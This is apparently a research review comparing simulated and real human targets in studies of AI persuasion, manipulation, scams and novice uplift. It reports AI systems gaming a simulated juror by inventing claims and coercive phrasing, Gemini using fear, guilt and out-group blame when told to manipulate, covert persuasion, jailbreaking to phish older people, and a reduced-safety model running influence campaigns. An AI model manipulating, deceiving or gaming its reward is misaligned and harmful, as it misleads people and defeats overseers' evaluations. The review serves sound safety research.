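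Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would shift towards the harmful belief.

The median change was close to zero, but responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average change, ignoring direction, was 15.7 points. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would give an average of about 18, so more people than it predicts probably barely changed, while a few changed a lot.

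Shen and colleagues then gave four language models each person's starting rating and the full conversation, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. The models' root-mean-square errors were 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. GPT-4o's error was the lowest, roughly a tenth below that baseline. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions.

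On average, GPT-4o predicted changes that were 1.3 points too low, while Llama 3.1 70B's predictions were 2.8 points too high. These biases are large compared with the average change, which was only about 3 points on a 100-point scale. All four models are now dated, so current ones may do better.

The models were forecasting the person's final rating and could read what the person had written during the conversation. A simulated target has to generate those replies as well as the rating, so it would probably be less accurate.

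Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score the conversations with four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to how much people were persuaded, with a correlation of 0.14. So a count of manipulative tactics may be a reasonable measure of a model's propensity to manipulate, but it is a poor measure of how well the manipulation works.

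### Human and simulated clients compared

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for simulated targets. The benchmark ranks language models by how well they influence simulated clients with detailed personas in debates, counselling sessions and requests for everyday favours such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the client and scores the conversation on 9-point scales.

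Han and colleagues tested their simulated clients against five people, who described themselves and held 50 debates in total with one persuader. Simulated clients based on those descriptions then had the same debates. The average score for persuasive effect was 4.94 with people and 4.77 with simulated clients. Scores for the paired conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, depending on the scale. Han and colleagues conclude that simulated clients can be used as a scalable substitute for human evaluation.

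That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. With 50 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.65, and the range is wider still because the debates came from only five people. The scores were also based on DeepSeek's judgements rather than the participants' own reports of whether they had changed their minds. If DeepSeek is wrong about what persuades people, it could make the same mistake as client and as judge.

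The larger problem is that all five people debated the same persuader, while the benchmark is meant to rank ten. Simulated clients could match people's average response to one persuader and still put the other nine in the wrong order. Moore and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility.

Han and colleagues also tested the simulated client on real forum debates. They removed the poster's final message, had the client write a replacement, and had the judge score how far the debate had persuaded the poster. With the posters' real final messages, the judge scored 96% at telling successful debates from unsuccessful ones, on the accuracy score that Fezzi used for cancer trials, where guessing would give 50%. With the simulated replies, it scored 66.9% when the client had a persona and 60.5% when it had none. Some drop was inevitable, since a real final message often reveals whether the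 poster was persuaded, but the simulated replies preserved little of the information that distinguished successful debates from unsuccessful ones.

The benchmark may also exaggerate the value of knowing the target. When persuaders could see the client's profile, their scores for persuasive effect rose by 18% on average. The simulated client is built from that profile, so an argument that fits it addresses nearly all the information behind the client's replies, whereas a real person has many concerns that no profile lists.

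### Replacing a rational bot with people

A simulated target can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, in a game where the target chooses among three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three outcomes, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

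The persuader wins if the target picks the persuader's favourite proposal. Revealing two particular facts achieves this, but revealing everything leads the target to a different proposal. In the harder version of the game, the persuader doesn't know what the target knows or values, and has to ask before deciding what to reveal.

The researchers first used a rational bot as the target. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and it chose strictly according to the values they had assigned it. They then replaced the bot with people who played the same role for a bonus, and finally with people who followed their own values. The table gives the persuaders' success rates in the harder version.

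| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% |

If o3 had been tested only on the bot, it would have looked almost harmless except when it was told what the target was thinking. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although its leads in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

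The change may have come partly from persuaders behaving differently with people. The researchers checked this by working out what the bot would have chosen after receiving the same information as the human targets. In the games with assigned values, o3 would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%. Most of the difference therefore came from how the targets responded.

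Moore, Cooper and colleagues suggest several reasons why people and the bot responded differently. People volunteered what they wanted, so o3 asked those with assigned values only 0.4 questions per game, compared with 4.7 for the bot. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, while people may have been willing to switch as a favour to the persuader. People who followed their own values could also change them. In one game, o3 tried to change what the target cared about by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

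Human targets with assigned values chose better than the bot in 19% of games and never chose worse, so the people weren't simply gullible. A target that follows its instructions perfectly can be less sensible than a person, as well as less realistic.

The numbers are uncertain because o3 played only 43 of the harder games against people with assigned values and 23 against people with their own values. The researchers also excluded many games in which the target's first choice didn't fit their values, including 224 of the 422 played by people with their own values. These exclusions probably made the remaining people more like the bot, so the true difference between bot and human targets could be larger.

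The bot made o3 look less persuasive than it was, but ordinary simulated targets probably make repetition alone seem too persuasive. Researchers therefore can't correct for simulated targets by always raising or always lowering their estimates.

### Training persuaders against a simulated target

An error in a simulated target matters more when developers train a persuader against it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn the most reward. If the reward is the change in a simulated target's belief, the model learns whatever moves that target, including tricks that would fail with people. For example, a persuader trained against an ordinary simulated target could learn to repeat itself and appear to be improving.

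Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The models were rewarded almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the smaller of the two main models moved the juror's belief by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49. It also made up more than six claims per case, up from about one.

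The trained model also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief". That might work on a language model that has to report its belief as a number, but it would sound odd to a person. Wei and colleagues didn't test the trained models on people, so it isn't clear how much of the gain was real persuasion. The result is worrying either way, because the model had learned to lie.

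Instructions that defined the forbidden strategies reduced their use at first, but this effect weakened as training went on. Subtracting reward for each forbidden strategy worked better, cutting their use by more than half, but it also limited how much more persuasive the models became. The same language model played the juror and checked for forbidden strategies, so any forbidden strategy it missed would have received no penalty.

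Another approach is to build better simulated targets. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, describe ordinary simulated targets as either unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. They gave each of their own targets a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity, and rules based on psychological theories. Under one rule, a strategy permanently stops working if the persuader repeats it more than twice without progress.

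A persuader trained in this environment won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best model trained without it. The improvement held when other language models played the targets. However, Liu and colleagues chose the exact rules themselves, and testing with other models can't reveal an error that all the models share.

Human data can help to set such rules. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used verdicts from 56,623 Old Bailey cases to estimate how judges weighed evidence. Simulated judges given these estimates matched the real verdicts better than those given personas. The researchers also found that persuaders trained against a mixture of targets did better on new simulated targets than those trained against one kind, probably because exploiting a single weakness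 was not enough to earn a high reward.

Even varied simulated targets can't show how a persuader will do with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in general. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users were more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong.

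A more accurate simulated target would make persuasion research more reliable, but it would also help someone train a manipulative chatbot. Moore and colleagues recommend safeguards such as human oversight and limits on a persuader's strategies. For researchers who only need to rank persuaders, an inexpensive check is to have people talk to a few of them about a harmless subject and see whether the ranking matches the one from simulated targets.

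## Manipulation tests with real people and with synthetic dialogues

A study of manipulation has to record what the AI system does as well as how people react. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They also had it talk to participants simulated by a language model, so its behaviour towards real and simulated people can be compared.

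### Three conditions and four outcomes

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might say how far they supported police use of live facial recognition, how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

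- Told to manipulate: participants discussed the topic with Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Covert goal only: Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Static cards: participants turned over cards with short written arguments and had no contact with the AI.

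The cards were one-sided too, so the study measured how much more a chatbot achieves than a biased leaflet does.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if the person started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards and crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were actions. Participants could commit in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and commit money, by giving up or staking part of a small bonus.

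### What changed people's minds

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after talking to Gemini by the odds after reading the cards, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the finance experiments, 327 of the 502 people who began on the other side flipped when Gemini was told to manipulate, so the odds were 327 to 175, or 1.87. With the cards, 153 of 435 flipped, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.44.

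In each table cell, the first figure is for when Gemini was told to manipulate, and the second is for when it had only the covert goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

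Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where it changed beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus. In public policy, it changed beliefs and won more signatures, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In health, it flipped more beliefs than the cards did only when it was told to manipulate. When it was given only a covert goal, it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

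For strengthened beliefs, the difference between the odds ratios in finance and health comes from the cards, so it doesn't show that people are more gullible about money than about health. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the relevant participants in finance and 59% in health, while the cards did so for 17% in finance and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they took the form of reviews by focus-group members, which may have appealed to people more than the views of financial analysts.

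A simulation of this experiment would therefore have to reproduce people's reactions to the cards as well as to the chatbot. Suppose simulated participants responded to the health chatbot exactly as people did, but the reviews moved them as little as the finance cards moved people. The odds ratio for strengthening health beliefs would be about 7 instead of 1.04, and Gemini would look dangerously manipulative on health, even though it did no better with real people than a few invented reviews.

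Participants also found the health chatbot less helpful and more repetitive than the others. Akbulut and colleagues think Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have made it follow its instructions closely. The repetition may not have caused the weak results, but repetition alone persuaded the simulated targets that Moore and colleagues tested, so those targets might have found this chatbot persuasive.

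### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons (four outcomes in three domains, against each of the two countries). British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 12. Most earlier studies of AI persuasion used Western participants, so a simulator that matches people in the UK and the US might still be wrong about India.

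These tests combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that Indian participants changed their minds or committed money at different rates overall, but not that Gemini's own effect differed between countries. The policies and investment funds also varied by country, so the materials could explain some of the differences. The supplements do not appear to have varied, though, and India still differed in all eight health comparisons.

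In both policy and health, the Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make commitments. A simulation that derived participants' actions from their opinions would wrongly predict fewer commitments. As Li and Ji found in the climate experiment, simulated people's actions tend to match their beliefs more closely than real people's do.

### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

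Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue in Gemini's replies to the policy participants. The cues include appeals to fear or guilt, blaming an out-group, false promises, false urgency, and remarks that make people doubt their own perceptions. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal.

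None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two Gemini conditions, even though the rate of cues more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate. Three of the four odds ratios were slightly higher with that instruction, so the cues may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. Across all three domains, the two conditions differed significantly in three of 12 comparisons, each time in favour of explicit manipulation.

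People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are weak correlations from an exploratory analysis, and the causation could run either way, since a model might appeal to fear because a person is already resisting. But they fit Shen and colleagues' finding that, in covertly steered advice, the number of manipulative tactics poorly predicted how far people moved.

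The cue rates are uncertain because a language model counted the cues. Its labels matched those of experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. People also disagreed about these harder cases. The rates therefore depend on the judge's threshold for counting a cue, and the comparison between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure alone.

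### Synthetic dialogues raised the cue rates

Akbulut and colleagues also generated synthetic dialogues about public policy, in which a second language model played the participant. Each persona it played had high or low expertise and high or low resistance. One, for instance, knew little about the topic but tended to challenge the chatbot's suggestions. A third version of the prompt told Gemini to help the person decide.

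| Gemini's instructions | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | not tested | 1.9% |

With simulated partners, the rate was 2.1 times as high as with real people when Gemini was told to manipulate, and 2.5 times as high when it had only a covert goal. In both settings, the rate was higher when Gemini was told to manipulate than when it had only a covert goal, and by a similar ratio (2.9 with simulated people and 3.4 with real ones). Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming an out-group were the three most common cues in these conditions with both simulated and real people.

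A developer could have correctly determined from the synthetic dialogues whether a new prompt made Gemini more manipulative. But if the developer allowed no more than 10% of replies to contain a cue, the covert-goal version would have passed when tested with people and failed when tested with simulated people.

The researchers think the higher rates probably arose because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. That is plausible, since they instructed half of the personas to be resistant, and a persuader may push harder when it meets resistance. A second possible cause is Gemini's prompt. With no real person involved, the researchers could instruct Gemini to act more adversarially than was acceptable in the human studies. If they did, part of the increase came from the prompt. Using identical prompts with real and simulated participants would separate the two causes.

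### Why propensity is easier to simulate than efficacy

In a test of propensity, Gemini writes every reply that the researchers score, and only the user is simulated. An appeal to fear is still Gemini's behavior when it is addressed to a simulated person, so errors in the simulation matter only if they change how Gemini behaves. In a test of efficacy, the simulated person's reaction is the result, so any error in that reaction directly affects the measurement. For example, a simulated person may report a change of mind about facial recognition when no real person's opinion has changed.

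This advantage shrinks if the system's behaviour depends heavily on how the user responds. Suppose a model uses a manipulative cue in 5% of its replies to users who go along with it and 40% of its replies to users who object. If real users object in one message in five, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12%. If simulated users object in three messages in five, the rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 40 = 26%. The simulated test more than doubles the measured rate, even though the model's tendencies are the same. Simulated users who were too agreeable would make a manipulative system look safe.

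Researchers can correct for this if they know what real conversations look like. In the example, they would calculate the rate separately for objections and for other messages, then combine the two in the proportions found among people, which brings the result back to 12%. They need human transcripts to find those proportions, but they don't need a new human experiment for each model. The correction covers only the differences that someone has thought to measure. Simulated users also have general flaws, such as being too polite and too clear, which could affect the tested model even after researchers adjust for the share of objections.

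Another option is to replay real people's messages to the model under test. The first reply requires no simulated user because it answers a message a real person wrote. The method becomes less reliable as the conversation continues, because the person's later messages responded to different replies. Even for first replies, the measured rate of manipulation can be misleading if the replayed conversations differ from those the model will have in actual use, as happened in a large field experiment on covert persuasion.

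### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue, for eight weeks, against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

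The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the gap arose because many people never received the treatment. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on those who did receive a covert argument because of the instruction was 0.068 SD, so not receiving the argument accounts for roughly a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five arose because a covert mention had much less effect than a full conversation. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the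 open one. Opinions may also have drifted back before the final survey, which came straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after the last covert mention.

Even a perfect simulation of the open conversation could fail to predict the 0.034 figure. Simulated users would have to bring up the economy as rarely as real people do, among questions about trips and recipes, and treat a passing remark about basic income just as casually. A researcher who instructs a simulated user to discuss basic income removes the main obstacle that the covert chatbot faced.

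The study also tested how well replays predict a chatbot's behaviour. Before the treatment began, the researchers replayed 100 real opening messages to the chatbot with its covert instructions. It raised basic income in 30% of conversations when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it. The rate in live use was 3.4%, so the replay overstated it by roughly seven to nine times, even though the opening messages came from real people. The replayed messages dated from the first four weeks, when participants were paid for tasks that included researching economic data, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to bring up the topic. In live use, a second model also deleted some mentions that looked forced.

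Replays were better at telling users apart. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's earlier conversations to estimate how often the covert chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings later had 2.4 times as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as the third with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The replays predicted the chatbot's propensity to attempt persuasion with each user fairly well, but did not predict its efficacy.

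People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A real company would have to weigh the risk of losing customers against the small change in opinion. Simulated users can't switch to a rival service unless the researcher provides one.

### Persuading people better than experts do

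The experiment on covert persuasion doesn't show that AI systems are poor persuaders once a conversation has started. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a British policy proposal. The table shows how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

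| Persuader | Movement in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

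The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

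This result would be a good test for simulated targets, because matching the average effect would not be enough. They would also have to rank the persuaders correctly and move about a third less when the AI slows down and shortens its messages. Part of that change may be impossible to simulate in the usual way, because a person who waits 92 seconds for a reply may get bored or think of an objection, while the wait has no effect on a language model. A simulated target could therefore reproduce the effect of the shorter messages but not that of the slower pace.

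Simulated targets would also have to be bad at spotting false claims. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Aher and colleagues found that simulated members of the public knew obscure facts that ordinary people don't, and a target that knows this much might reject false claims that would have convinced a person.

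The gap was wider for action. In the last of the four experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years. A simulated person can only make a hypothetical donation, because it has no money to lose.

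Most of the persuasion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A simulated target doesn't live through months in which it could forget the conversation or hear the other side. Researchers can tell it that six months have passed, but they are then measuring the model's prediction of what people forget.

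### The ethical case for simulation and its limit

All of these experiments had low stakes. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements, put only small bonuses at risk, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. They consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so their study can't measure how many people a chatbot could talk into emptying a savings account or giving up a medical treatment.

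Consent also constrains tests with real people. In April 2025, the moderators of ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months, some under invented personal histories. Users of the forum had agreed to hear arguments against their views, but not to take part in an experiment with undisclosed AI. They protested, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive material. But people who expect persuasion may resist it more, so the warning may make the measured effect too small.

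Simulation avoids both problems. A simulated pensioner can lose everything without anyone being hurt, and researchers can give the tested model instructions that no ethics board would allow them to use on people. This argument is strong for propensity, because researchers can measure whether a model will try to persuade without anyone having to be persuaded. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported whether recent models would agree to argue for things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost always declined on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, which is alarming.

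The argument is weaker for efficacy, because experiments too harmful to run on people have no human results to check a simulation against. If 40% of simulated pensioners gave in, a researcher would have little basis for saying whether the figure for real pensioners is 4% or 60%.

Researchers could narrow this gap by testing simulations at several levels of stakes that are safe for people. Akbulut and colleagues already measured outcomes with different stakes. When they told Gemini to manipulate people about public policy, 40% signed the petition and 15% gave money. If a simulator matched both figures, and continued to match human behavior as the sums rose from $1 to $20, researchers could trust it more at $100 than one checked only on opinions. If its errors grew with the stakes, they would know not to extrapolate. These sums are still far below a person's life savings, and large losses may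 involve fear, shame or desperation that small ones don't.

Safety concerns also restrict access to some existing human data. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements and 24 example conversations, but a UK AI Security Institute policy prevents them from sharing the other transcripts. The transcripts often contain personal details, and anyone who had them together with the persuasion results could use them to train a more persuasive model. The same records would also be useful for building realistic simulated targets.

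### How developers test their models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas where future models could pose severe risks. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues with human participants expand on the results released with that model, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes these studies as the foundation of its manipulation testing for its models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also includes harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), alongside cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

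Anthropic tests influence campaigns on simulated targets. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes simulated social media platforms where the model must run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario it tries to lower turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between social groups. No one could ethically run such campaigns on real voters. The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit posting, and Claude models play the users. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 48 campaigns per model.

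Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training to see what it could do if it didn't refuse. Its median scores on the two tasks at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

These scores fell in the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for manipulation risk, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were not people and because the model scored so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between very capable models. The threshold requires a model to run deceptive operations with less than 10% human oversight, and also to build and exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target's awareness.

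A simulated environment can provide good evidence on the first requirement, because the model actually creates the accounts, writes the posts and adapts when the platform bans it. The second requirement concerns effects on people. A harder simulation would fix the problem of scores near the maximum, but it still wouldn't show those effects. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation. To settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company would need some evidence from human participants, even if only from a test of mild, harmless versions of the same tactics.

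## Simulated victims, users and novices in studies of misuse

Studies of misuse involve two kinds of people. Some are possible victims, such as people who receive a phishing email that tries to trick them into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Others are possible offenders, and researchers want to know whether AI lets novices do harm they couldn't do alone.

### Phishing and scams tested on people

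Researchers can safely send people fake phishing emails, because a click can lead to a page that explains the study. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues automated both researching and contacting each target. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), 54% of recipients clicked, about the same as for human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In a 2022 modelling study, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about the technology. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, some of whom clicked.

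Other studies ask people to judge emails instead of sending them any. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated personalised emails written by AI and another rated real phishing emails from an industry archive. The AI-written emails got lower suspicion ratings, although both groups had moderate knowledge of phishing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the archive emails were probably less personalised.

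*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much background detail AI-written emails contained and asked people what they would do with each one. Their answers changed with the amount of detail. The study calls a choice to open the link "click intention" and warns that this is not the same as observed clicking. A simulated recipient can only give a stated intention. It responds to one email at a researcher's request, with no distractions, whereas a real employee may click while hurrying to a meeting.

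Longer scams depend on trust that builds over days. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers invited people to a study of how relationships form online. Each participant chatted for a week with two partners, one of them a language model, and learned about the model only afterwards. Both partners followed the same seven-day plan, which the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports that 46% of participants in this study complied with the AI partner, compared with 18% for the human partners.

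The experiment shows that a language model can keep up a convincing relationship for a week with people who don't suspect it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* concludes that AI already outperforms human operators at this kind of scam, but the human partners came from the first author's university, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms professional criminals.

These human results could be used to check simulated victims. A good simulation of the phishing experiment would reproduce both the 54% and the 12% click rates, and a simulated victim that clicked on everything would be far from both. The checks on simulated targets in persuasion research, such as Han and colleagues' debates with five people, provide little evidence about whether a simulated victim would hand over money as a person would.

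### Why an average victim misses the largest losses

Even an accurate click rate would leave out most of what matters about fraud, because a click often costs nothing and a few people lose a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people receive a fraudulent investment offer, with these invented results:

| People | Loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 980 | $0 | $0 |
| 18 | $200 | $3,600 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

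The average loss is about $104, but nobody lost that amount, and two people account for about 97% of the total. A simulation in which everyone behaves like a typical person would show no harm, and one that matched the average would show many trivial losses.

The error could lead a bank to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose one safeguard prevents all 18 small losses and another prevents one of the two large ones. The first cuts the number of victims from 20 to 2 but reduces the total loss by only 3%, while the second leaves 19 victims but reduces the total loss by 48%. The first would score better on a benchmark that counts how many simulated victims give in.

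A small simulation could miss rare, large losses even if each simulated person were perfectly realistic. If the chance of a large loss is 2 in 1,000, a test with 200 simulated people would contain no large loss about two thirds of the time. Researchers can simulate far more than 200 people, but they would still need to check that the model gets the rare cases right, and no ethical experiment can let people lose $50,000 to provide a comparison. Records of real fraud could show how common such losses are, but not how the same victims would have responded to a different scam.

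People also differ in how often they fall for the same trick. Many employers send their staff harmless phishing emails as a test, and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed who clicks repeatedly. Employees who have clicked before are more likely to click again, and the study found that this mostly reflects stable differences between employees rather than a habit formed by clicking.

Differences in how susceptible people are to phishing change how many of them a campaign eventually catches. If 100 employees each receive ten phishing emails and have a 10% chance of clicking each time, about 65 of them will click at least once. If 20 employees have a 50% chance each time and the other 80 never click, the overall click rate is still 10%, but only about 20 people will ever click. A simulation that starts a fresh session for each email can easily produce the first pattern, because only the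 persona carries over. To produce the second, the researcher would have to know which personal details make someone vulnerable and include them in the persona.

### Trials with real novices

On the offender's side, the best evidence comes from uplift trials, which randomly give some people access to AI and compare how well the groups perform. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in synthetic biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled a dual-use workflow (one with both beneficial and harmful applications). One group had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models from mid-2025, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

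Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Less demanding measures suggested a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people got through with AI than without it. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but this estimate is also uncertain, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

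The way participants used AI helps explain the small benefit. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that 40% of them never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. On one task, the models often gave incorrect answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found the models less useful as the study went on.

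AI made a much larger difference to tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems that experts had tried. The study was smaller and only partly randomised. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical backgrounds were each assigned to one condition.

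The AI models often did better alone than the novices who were using them, because the novices asked the wrong questions or trusted the wrong answers. In a study of uplift, a simulated novice has to reduce the AI's performance as much as real novices do.

A trial of computer hacking skills, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, had mostly inconclusive results. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people on three series of security challenges and gave half of the people access to AI. Almost nobody finished the harder two series, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the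 first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going.

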